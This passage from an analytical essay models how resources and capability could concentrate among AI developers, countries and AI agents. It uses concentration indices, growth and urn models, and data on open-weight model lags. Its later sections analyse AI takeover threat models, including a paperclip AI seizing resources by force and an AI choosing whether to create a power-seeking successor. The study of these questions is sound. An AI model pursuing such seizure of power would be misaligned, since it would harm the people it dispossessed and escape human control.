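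Copying may instead work with a fixed delay, so that the follower is always as large as the leader was L months earlier. If the leader doubles every D months, the ratio between them is 2^(L/D), and H reaches 0.9 when the delay is 4.2 doubling times. The effect of a given delay therefore depends on how fast the leader grows. With a six-month delay, H is 0.51 if the leader doubles once a year, but 0.97 if it doubles every month, because it is then 64 times as large as the follower.

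Strong copying can accompany very fast growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research organisations whose AI systems help build the next generation. Each organisation has a reproduction number, which compares how much a small gain in capability boosts later research with how much harder the research has become. When this number is above one, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Gains also pass between organisations.

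If two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and 0.5 from their rival's, gains they share reproduce at 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so both speed up. One laboratory's lead over the other reproduces at only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it fades. If the numbers are instead 1.1 from their own work and 0.05 from their rival's, shared gains reproduce at 1.15 and a lead reproduces at 1.05, so the lead grows. Whether self-improvement concentrates power therefore depends on how much of it stays inside one laboratory, and an observer can learn little about that from the overall pace.

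In Burtsev's simulations, three closed laboratories with little exchange grew further apart in capability. In an open network, where no laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, the first laboratory took 2.8 years to get from his illustrative threshold for general AI to the one for superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years among the closed laboratories. He chose the parameters to separate mechanisms, so these times mean little. He also assumes that research gets harder near a limit, which eventually ends the acceleration in every scenario.

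### Davidson's argument about countries

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson applies increasing returns to whole economies. He considers whether a country could grow, without aggression, to the point of having what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military responses.

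Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Davidson uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) here to mean AI that can do all the work people do, mental and physical. With AGI, output could buy more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. He argues that growth would keep accelerating, and illustrates this with the equation above for b = 1, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If countries neither traded nor copied each other, the one with the largest economy would eventually produce over 99 percent of world output, and H would be above 0.98.

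Trade changes this conclusion, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If growth began to accelerate in every country at the same time and the other 75 percent traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson's condition is therefore that the leader, or a trading bloc that includes it, starts with more than half of world output.

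He thinks the United States could pass half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Multiplying the American share of 25 percent by eight would give an impossible 200 percent, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1 to 3 up to 8 to 3, which gives 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

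Starting with just over half is a weak guarantee that a leader will outgrow everyone else. By the formula for b = 1, a bloc with 51 percent would have to grow about 415-fold before H reached 0.9, with no trade or copying between the bloc and everyone else in all that time. A bloc with 60 percent would have to grow 34-fold, and one with 70 percent 13-fold. How much AI raises the leader's initial share therefore matters a great deal, more than the condition of starting above half suggests.

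No country makes everything it needs, which makes it hard for a leader to stop trading. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson accepts that a sudden break might cut output threefold, but points out that if everyone suffered the same cut, the leader would still have more than half of total output. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate trade on terms that preserved its lead. Davidson doesn't find the objection convincing, because an economy that doubles every few weeks would recover quickly. His argument seems weaker if the leader depends on the others more than they depend on it, since its share would then fall when trade stopped.

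Copying may help rivals keep up with a leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. Chinese developers reproduced American methods for training reasoning models, and OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first such model, gave rivals useful clues. A customer who buys access to a model can train another one on its output, and someone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

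The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by directing production in Germany, for example, but the robots made there would be in Germany and would build more robots there. The US government could ban such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and give business to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to AI itself, in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it.

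If a bloc outgrows everyone else, some of its members could later outgrow the rest of the bloc in the same way. Among 100 people with equal resources, 51 could band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same, and so on. If each majority is as small as possible, the next groups have 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 people. Neither of the last two has more than half the resources, so H calculated over individual people stops at 0.5. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first majority. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

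### Space, and a single company

Growth on Earth must eventually stop, and followers could then catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so growth could continue much further in space. Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's resources.

New resources might not raise H at all. If two blocs produce 60 and 40 percent of output and divide the new resources in the same proportion, H stays at 0.52. If the first bloc to arrive can take 90 percent, H rises towards 0.82 as the new resources far exceed the old ones. H passes 0.98 only if one bloc takes more than 99 percent. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive would have such an advantage. Other countries would have good reason to object in advance.

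He also considers a single company, which he thinks unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps after automating its own research and buying up most of the world's computing power. Then it would have to control more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. That would still be only 56 percent of the total, so H over capital would be at most 0.51.

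Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, robots and factories would take about a year to double. At that pace the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the race should start when AI has stopped improving rapidly through software alone, because the company's AI would by then be much better at designing machines. This makes faster doubling more plausible, though the company would still need to avoid government intervention throughout.

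### Whether copying would keep pace

One reply to Davidson is that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If one country's economy and technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and products would be obsolete before anyone had worked out how to copy them. Secrets might also become easier to keep, because a laboratory run by AI systems has few employees who could talk or defect, and rivals can't place human spies in jobs done by programs.

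The reply is strongest if the followers have no comparable AI. If they have it, it could speed up their copying too, and copying should be easier than inventing because the copier starts with the finished product. Followers might also rent the leader's systems, particularly if several companies in the leading country competed to sell access. But a single company working closely with its government could refuse to sell it to them.

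Under the fixed-delay formula, if growth becomes ten times faster and the delay ten times shorter, L/D stays the same and so does H. If growth speeds up but the delay stays at six months, H rises towards one. Nobody knows how delays would change once AI did most of the research, so today's delays are only a starting point for estimating H.

### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. On 15 September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that these models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's figure agrees with a four-month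 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A delay of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 doublings, or a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Two holders in that ratio would have an H of 0.54. Task length isn't a resource that agents divide between them, so this is only a rough indication, but 0.8 doublings is far below the 4.2 that an H of 0.9 requires.

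Mozilla also estimates that open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Two fitted curves seem too little evidence for that forecast, since part of the open models' speed may come from copying and would disappear once there was nothing left to copy. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its estimate compares models that run on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index.

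Other measurements give somewhat different delays. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open models take to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, puts the delay near the top of that range.

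Closed models' lead over open ones has shrunk and then grown again. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimates of the average lead on leading benchmarks, which fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to half a point that August and almost nothing in February 2025, then rose to 3.3 points. Closed developers seem able to reopen a gap with a new method, in this case training models to reason at length, which followers then take some months to learn.

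The lead among closed developers has also changed hands. OpenAI was once years ahead of everyone, but which company now leads in capability depends on the test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best in the institute's simulated network attacks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Under increasing returns, a follower with the same value of a as the leader never overtakes it. OpenAI has lost first place in revenue, which is evidence against the simplest form of that model. Increasing returns could still appear later, after AI has taken over more of the research.

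### Whether AI research shows increasing returns

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what increasing returns would require in AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which better algorithms make the growth rate rise while staff and computing power stay fixed. This corresponds to a positive b in the growth equation above.

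Their test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this ratio at 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The third is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient, which they estimate at 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, the second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

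Nobody has measured that number directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three numbers 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

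Even 9 percent may be too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point. Computing power used by AI researchers has also grown very quickly, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. That would put the first number below 1 and the threshold above 15 percent.

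An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the current return would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The laboratories' own measurements suggest that AI is doing much more of the research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

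None of these figures shows increasing returns by itself. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so progress could speed up without feedback. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily produce better models. Progress that accelerated while staff and computing power stayed constant would be a clearer sign, but large laboratories are unlikely to hold both constant deliberately.

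Any acceleration could be short. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing, the whole process would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts. They also suggest that AI may improve at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, well before it improves at messier work. A spurt might still give one laboratory a large lead, but if laboratories start nearly level, a twofold gain would raise H very little under the formula for b = 1.

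Revenue can also create feedback, because better models earn more money to spend on the chips and data that improve the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within individual firms, even though AI has had little measurable effect on the wider economy. This feedback favours whichever developer turns capability into revenue fastest. The advantage is weaker while investors cover losses, since a developer that falls behind can keep buying chips as long as investors believe it will recover.

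### Millidge's case for several AIs

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) argues that a future with many AIs of comparable power is more likely than a singleton. To become a singleton, an AI would have to improve itself so fast that its capability doubled many times before its nearest competitor caught up. This is the fixed-delay model again, in which H would reach 0.9 if the leader's capability doubled 4.2 times during the delay.

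He doubts that doublings could come so quickly. Early arguments for an intelligence explosion often assumed that an AI would think at the speed of a computer chip and could improve itself within hours. Today's largest models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and training a successor takes three to six months. A developer with a six-month lead would therefore train one or two successors before others caught up. New power plants and chip factories take even longer to build.

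He also suspects that the returns to intelligence are diminishing. Each constant reduction in a model's errors requires doubling the training resources, and algorithms have improved at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew quickly. Moore's law is a partial counterexample, since chips improved exponentially for long periods when, as far as he knows, spending and staff did not grow that fast. He admits the evidence is circumstantial. An AI that could learn new skills continuously, without a new training run, might improve much faster than today's AI companies do.

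Millidge also gives the opposing case. A leader might keep compounding its advantage without ever having a decisive moment, as the largest empire does in strategy games such as *Civilization*. Human organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow, which limits the advantage of size. Copies of one AI could exchange information far faster than people and might have fewer conflicting interests, so they could keep benefiting from scale for longer.

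But compounding alone does not raise H. If returns to scale are only proportional, as he roughly assumes, growth is exponential, and a head start of a few months gives a constant ratio between leader and follower. The absolute gap widens, but the shares stay the same. For the leader's share to approach one, larger AIs must also grow proportionally faster (b > 0). Freedom from coordination problems would remove one thing that makes b negative, but it wouldn't by itself make b positive.

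His main reason to expect several AIs is that the others would see the danger and ally against the leader. Players in multiplayer strategy games do this, often settling into two evenly matched alliances, or occasionally three. H, calculated over alliances, would then be 0.5 or 0.33. He recognises that the comparison with games is loose, because players can communicate instantly and usually care only about winning.

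The close race between today's laboratories is weak evidence for or against one of them outgrowing the rest. Millidge observes that people who expect a singleton also predict a close race beforehand, since everyone wants to be first. By Davidson's condition, a coalition against the eventual leader would need more than half of the relevant resources. Its members would also have to keep sharing technology with each other, and the leader could try to break up the coalition by offering each member better terms to leave.

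## Monopoly by luck and early advantage

A leader that outgrows its rivals usually has some advantage, such as greater size or better technology. But H can also approach one among identical agents that start out equal, because chance gives one of them a lead that then grows or never fully disappears.

### When success attracts more success

Suppose units of a resource, such as new customers, arrive one at a time. Each goes to agent i with probability proportional to xᵢᵏ, where xᵢ is the number of units agent i already has. Mathematicians call this an urn model. If k is 0, size makes no difference. If k is 1, an agent twice as large as its rival is twice as likely to get the next unit, and if k is 2, four times as likely.

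In *Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem*, Chung, Handjani and Jungreis (2003) prove what happens in the long run to n agents that each start with one unit. The values of H follow from their results.

| Exponent k | Shares in the long run | H in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | All equal | 1/n |
| Exactly 1 | Settle at random values | 2/(n + 1) on average |
| Above 1 | One agent's share approaches 100% | 1 |

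The proof for k = 1 can be illustrated with two agents and points dropped at random on a line. The first point divides the line in two, and each agent gets one side. Each later point is equally likely to land in any of the gaps between existing points, and each side has one more gap than it has points. If each agent's holding is one plus the number of points on its side, the process is exactly the urn model. Each agent's final share is the length of its side as a fraction of the line, so every split is equally likely.

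The average of s² is then 1/3, and the average of H = s² + (1 − s)² is 2/3. H ends above 0.9 in about 11 percent of cases. Chance matters most early on, when the agents hold few units. If the two agents start with ten units each, H averages only 0.52 in the long run, and with a hundred each it averages 0.502.

With k = 2, each agent still has an even chance of winning the first unit, but the winner then has two units to the other's one and wins the next with probability 4/5. Its chance rises with each further win in a row, to 9/10 and then 16/17. Each agent has a 27 percent chance of winning every unit from the start, according to a formula in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* by Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, so in 54 percent of cases one of the two never gains anything. The agent that wins the first unit ends up with the monopoly about 88 percent of the time. Mitzenmacher, Oliveira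 and Spencer (2004) show that one agent gets every unit after some point, so the monopoly is complete.

That point can be very far off. If we ignore further luck, two agents follow the growth equation from the previous section with b = k − 1. The table shows the total at which H reaches 0.9 when the agents start with 60 and 40 units.

| Exponent k | Total units when H reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 |
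| 2 | 2,100 |
| 1.5 | 13,000 |
| 1.1 | 76 billion |

The theorem guarantees a monopoly in all four cases, but with k = 1.1 and one unit per customer, reaching it would take more customers than there are in the world. The eventual loser can also keep gaining units for a long time. According to *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, the chance that it collects more than N units, for large N, falls in proportion to 1/N^(k−1). With k = 1.1, making N a thousand times larger only halves that chance.

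Chung and colleagues also model new competitors by letting each unit found a new agent with a fixed probability q. If k is above 1, a single agent still wins almost all the other units, so its share approaches 1 − q and H approaches (1 − q)². If q is 0.1, for example, H approaches 0.81. The newcomers stay tiny, and with k = 2 only finitely many ever reach three units. If k = 1, the newcomers gradually reduce every older agent's share towards zero. The model probably understates what entrants can do, because a real entrant with billions of dollars from investors needn't start with one unit.

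The effect of luck also depends on whether customers arrive singly or in crowds, and it is greatest when early customers arrive slowly enough to see what the others chose. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) studies a version in which many units arrive together and choose independently. Suppose k is 1, two agents have one unit each, and a thousand units arrive at once. Each agent gets about 500, give or take 16, and H stays near 0.50 instead of averaging 2/3, as it would if the units arrived one at a time.

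### Lock-in among customers with different tastes

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a reason why customers might behave like this. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he considers two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the customers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. He later published the argument as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

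Suppose that a customer's preference is worth as much as 9.5 extra users. Until one technology leads by ten users, each customer chooses the one they prefer, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. Once A leads by ten, even customers who prefer B choose A from then on. It takes 100 customers on average for one technology to gain a ten-user lead, and each technology is equally likely to win.

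A head start improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it. If A starts five users ahead, the random steps leave its expected lead at five. The lead must end at +10 or −10, so A's chance P of winning satisfies 10P − 10(1 − P) = 5, which gives P = 75 percent.

H gives almost no warning of lock-in. If lock-in happens after exactly 100 customers, the split is then 55 to 45 and H is 0.505, although a monopoly is already certain. H reaches 0.9 only after about 850 customers.

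Arthur concludes that the winner need not be the better technology and that a small subsidy to the loser has no effect after lock-in. He also notes that both technologies can survive if extra users eventually stop adding benefits. In this example, if a technology stopped improving after its fifth user, the benefit could never outweigh a preference worth 9.5 users, and customers would keep choosing by taste.

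### How well this fits AI systems

Reputation and user data are the features of AI systems most likely to reinforce an early advantage. The most direct evidence for reputation comes from the simulated freelance market, where one agent could dominate under some conditions even though all the agents acted at random. This is weak evidence about real markets because the platform's designers chose how much reputation counted.

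The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is evidence against strong reinforcement from user data between equal agents. With k = 1, OpenAI's expected share would have stayed at 86 percent, where it was at the start of 2025, but by September 2026 its actual share was 41 percent. Even if each unit were as large as $1 billion, so that OpenAI started with six units and Anthropic with one, the chance of OpenAI's share settling below 41 percent would be about half a percent. A higher k would make that even less likely. The comparison is loose, since annual revenue is not an accumulated stock of units.

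Equal agents with k below 1 would have moved towards equal shares, which is roughly what happened. But Anthropic might have had the better product for the customers who spend most, in which case k could still be above 1. Estimating k would require comparing developers with equally good models but different numbers of users.

### Random growth without any advantage of size

H can approach one without reinforcement. Under Gibrat's law, a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size. A firm of any size might grow by 60 percent in a good year and shrink by 40 percent in a bad one.

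In a simple model, two agents start with equal holdings. Each year the logarithm of each holding changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other agent and of earlier years. After t years, the logarithm of the ratio between the holdings has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2t). H is above 0.9 when one agent is more than 17.9 times as large as the other, which means this logarithm is above 2.89 or below −2.89. After 16 years the logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.83, so the chance that H is above 0.9 is about 31 percent.

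| Years | Chance that H is above 0.9 | Chance that H is above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 31% | 6% |
| 100 | 68% | 45% |
| 400 | 84% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 94% |

H approaches one "in probability", which means that the chance of finding it near one at time t approaches 100 percent as t grows. H does not stay near one permanently, because the logarithm of the ratio is a one-dimensional random walk, which always returns to zero eventually. At each return, the agents are level and H is back at 0.5. These returns become rarer because H is below 0.9 only within a fixed range of the walk's values, while the walk's typical distance from zero grows in proportion to √t.

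Under random growth, the leader has a 50 percent chance of changing at least once between years 100 and 200, and the same chance between years 1,000 and 2,000. Even when H has reached 0.9, the leader has a 31 percent chance of losing its place within the next 16 years. A high H is therefore much less secure under random growth than the same H under strong reinforcement.

The urn model can also produce a permanent leader without concentration. According to *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, one agent eventually takes a permanent lead whenever k is above 1/2. If k is also below 1, the leader's share still falls towards everyone else's.

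Random growth takes much longer to concentrate resources when there are many agents. If a million agents start with equal resources, H is only about 0.00005 after 16 years, because any one agent's lucky gains are small compared with the total. Someone who treats each running copy of a model as an independent agent would therefore expect a very low H for decades, but copies with the same weights would share much of their luck.

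An AI developer that reinvests its revenue in chips and research risks an amount roughly proportional to its size, and a training run can turn out better or worse than planned. Shocks that affect every developer by the same proportion, such as a chip shortage, leave their shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index unchanged.

The available data don't fit the example very well. Between the start of 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue went from a sixth of OpenAI's to 1.4 times OpenAI's. With a yearly volatility of 0.5, a swing that large in either direction has a probability of about 2 percent. Either luck plays a larger part in this industry than the example assumes, or Anthropic had a lasting advantage. One pair of companies over 21 months is too little data to tell which. Steady copying would also keep H from approaching one.

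### Fair bets that end with one winner

In the yard-sale model, pairs of agents meet at random and toss a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. On average, neither gains or loses from a toss. Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014), in *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, prove that one agent nevertheless ends up with everything. They show that the Gini coefficient rises to one in an equation that describes a very large number of agents.

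For a fixed number of agents, there is a shorter argument using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H. Suppose two agents with shares a and b bet a stake d. After the bet, the squares of their shares add up to either (a + d)² + (b − d)² or (a − d)² + (b + d)², which average a² + b² + 2d². Each bet therefore raises H by 2d² on average. Since H cannot exceed one, the stakes must eventually shrink to zero. Each stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, so at most one agent can keep a lasting share.

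Suppose two agents start with half the wealth each and repeatedly bet 20 percent of the poorer one's wealth. The first bet leaves them with 60 and 40 percent, so H is 0.52. H averages 0.533 after the second bet and 0.546 after the third. The poorer agent tends to lose wealth because its gains and losses are both percentages of what it has. If it wins 20 percent and then loses 20 percent, it has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it started with. Once it is far behind, it typically loses half its wealth every 34 bets. The bets are still fair on average because its rare winning streaks bring large gains that offset these losses.

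Because the bets are fair, an agent's expected share never changes. Its final share is either 0 or 100 percent, so its chance of winning everything equals its starting share. An agent with 10 percent at the start has a 10 percent chance of becoming the monopolist.

Of the three models, this one seems least connected to AI. It could describe AI agents that trade financial assets with each other, or firms that repeatedly gamble on contracts no larger than the smaller firm can afford to lose. But AI developers get most of their revenue from customers, and a successful training run doesn't take an equal amount away from a rival. The odds are also unlikely to be fair if one agent is better at trading.

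### Redistribution as a brake

A small flow from richer to poorer agents is enough to stop the yard-sale model from ending in monopoly. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes the version that Boghosian studied, in which every agent gives up a small percentage of its wealth at each step and all agents share the proceeds equally. Wealth then settles into a stable distribution with many small holders and a long tail of large ones.

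Preventing monopoly does not necessarily make H low. For two agents betting 20 percent of the poorer one's wealth, treating the bets as a continuous random process gives an approximate long-run average of H.

| Wealth shared out after each bet | Average H in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | About 0.90 |
| 1% | About 0.71 |
| 10% | About 0.55 |

With a flow of 0.1 percent, the poorer agent always recovers eventually, but at a typical moment the richer one still has nearly everything.

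Redistribution can also fail to prevent concentration if the richer party has better odds, an advantage that *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015) adds to the model. The critical point comes where redistribution is exactly as strong as this advantage, according to *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020). If redistribution is weaker, a single agent keeps a substantial fraction of all wealth, however many other agents there are.

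Trade can also limit the concentration that random proportional growth produces. Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, combine the two in a model where each agent spends a fixed fraction of its wealth on what others produce. They measure concentration with H, which physicists call the inverse participation ratio. If everyone trades with everyone, any steady rate of trade keeps H near zero in a large population, because a rich agent spends more than it earns from the others.

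The result changes when each agent has only a few trading partners. In Bouchaud and Mézard's simulations with four partners on average, the threshold is about 4 percent of wealth a year for the volatility of 0.5 used above. Below that threshold, a handful of agents hold much of the total wealth. If the agents form a chain and trade only with their neighbours, trade cannot prevent concentration in a large population. Income taxes reduce concentration in the fully connected version, especially if the government redistributes the revenue. A wealth tax can increase concentration if there is also an income tax and the government does not redistribute the wealth tax revenue.

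Among AI developers, redistribution that slows concentration could come from published research, employees who change jobs, taxes, or payments to rivals, such as Anthropic's spending on Google's computing power. There is fairly good evidence that technology spreads between developers, because open-weight models keep catching up with the best closed models within months. The evidence is much weaker for money and chips. A follower can copy a training method without owning the leader's data centre, so redistribution might keep H low for capability while H for computing power continues to rise.

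## Taking resources by force

In the yard-sale model, agents risk their wealth only in fair bets. An agent that can take a rival's resources by force needs neither luck nor faster growth, and in the simplest model of this, H reaches 1 immediately. Other models include the resources needed to become strong, the effort of fighting and the time a rival needs to prepare a defence. In some of these models, several agents survive.

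### The jungle economy

In 2007 the economists Piccione and Rubinstein described a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take goods from weaker ones instead of trading for them. In their model, taking goods uses up no resources, and weak agents cannot combine against a strong one. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the model to Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

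If the AI is stronger than every human, and would still benefit from one more unit of resources when it held almost everything, it takes everything and H is 1. Even a tiny advantage is enough, because the outcome depends only on how the agents rank in strength.

H depends just as much on how much the AI can use. If it takes the 60 percent of resources it can use and many people hold the rest, H is only about 0.36. Paperclips currently require certain metals and machines, so a paperclip maker would leave most other resources alone unless it learned to convert them. In Gans's model, it invests in better technology as long as each additional unit of resources put into research makes more than one extra unit usable. If that stops being true before all resources are usable, H stays below one.

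### What it costs to become strong

Gans ranks people by strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and the person at strength s holds resources f(s). A new AI would not start out stronger than everyone, so the model lets it acquire strength s at a cost c(s). An AI that reaches strength y takes everything from everyone weaker and ends up with their combined holdings minus c(y).

Gans shows that the AI goes all the way to the top if f(s) > c′(s) at every s, meaning that each person's holdings are worth more than the extra strength needed to take them. His alternative condition, that f rises no faster than the marginal cost c′ and still exceeds it at the top, is a special case of the first. If the gap between f and c′ never widens on the way up and is positive at the top, it must be positive everywhere.

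Suppose, for example, that everyone starts with equal holdings that total 1, and that c(s) = as²/2. The marginal cost of overpowering the strongest person is then a. If a is below 1, the AI takes everything. If a is above 1, it stops at strength 1/a and holds a share of 1/(2a − 1) of the remaining resources.

| Marginal cost at the top (a) | AI's share | H |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.1 | 83% | 0.69 |
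| 1.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.11 |

H falls quickly once overpowering the strongest people takes more resources than they own. Anything that makes them harder to overpower, such as better security, could therefore greatly reduce H even if the AI remained the strongest single agent.

The AI must also pay for each step out of what it has already taken. Suppose that the strong own most of the resources, with f(s) = 3s², and that strength costs 0.5 per unit. Taking everything would leave the AI with a profit of 0.5. But the weakest people own so little that the AI would run out of money before it reached anyone rich, unless it started with capital worth about 14 percent of everyone else's holdings. Gans notes that arguments that an AI could take over usually get past this stage by assuming that it can persuade people or trade with them. An AI developer with rich investors might not face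 the problem.

### Would an AI create a stronger AI?

Gans then argues that a paperclip AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then face the same choice as a person deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence. The specialist would be stronger than its creator, have different interests, and want more resources than its creator has. It would use everything to gain more power, including the resources its creator had been turning into paperclips.

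A paperclip AI that understood this would never create the specialist. It would create research AIs, which have no power to take its resources, and these would refuse to create a power-seeker for the same reason. AIs could then get resources only through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that a paperclip AI could not make people worse off. (H could still rise through ordinary growth.)

Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over what it takes. The specialist could never be sure that it had gathered enough power or that its creator would not need it again, so it might keep accumulating power instead of switching itself off. A superintelligent creator might be better than people at specifying goals, but Gans sees no easy way to show that it would be good enough.

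This seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because the proof assumes that the specialist never gives anything back. Suppose instead that the specialist has a probability p of staying loyal and delivering everything, and otherwise takes all its creator has. If the creator has a share w of the world's resources and its output is proportional to its resources, it gains on average by creating the specialist whenever p is greater than w. An AI with 1 percent of resources would therefore accept a 98 percent chance of losing them. If it valued resources by their square root, and so disliked risk, it would still accept any chance of success above 10 percent. Gans's argument therefore applies much more strongly to an AI that already has a lot than to one that has almost nothing to lose.

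The argument also fails if an AI can strengthen itself while keeping its goals, since it then creates no rival. Gans acknowledges this and leaves open whether such self-improvement is possible. Copies of the same AI raise a similar difficulty, because copies that share a goal might not have the conflict of interest that his argument depends on.

If one of many AIs creates a power-seeker, the others could lose their resources even if they create none. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 1 percent chance of creating a power-seeker, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. An AI that expected to lose its resources this way would have less reason to refrain from creating one itself. A person could also build a power-seeking AI directly, which the argument does not rule out.

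### Decisiveness

In the jungle the stronger side always wins everything. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studies a less extreme kind of conflict, in which each contestant divides its effort between producing and fighting. By anarchy he means a system where participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. The standard formula for such a contest is

winnings₁/winnings₂ = (effort₁/effort₂)ᵏ,

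where k is the decisiveness of fighting. If one side fights twice as hard, it wins 1.4 times as much when k is 0.5, twice as much when k is 1, and four times as much when k is 2. The urn model used the same rule, with past success in place of fighting effort.

Low decisiveness protects weak contestants because their first units of effort bring large returns. Against a rival with 100 units of effort, one unit wins 9 percent of the resources if k is 0.5, but only 0.01 percent if k is 2. A contestant with almost nothing can therefore recover when k is 0.5, but has little reason to fight when k is 2.

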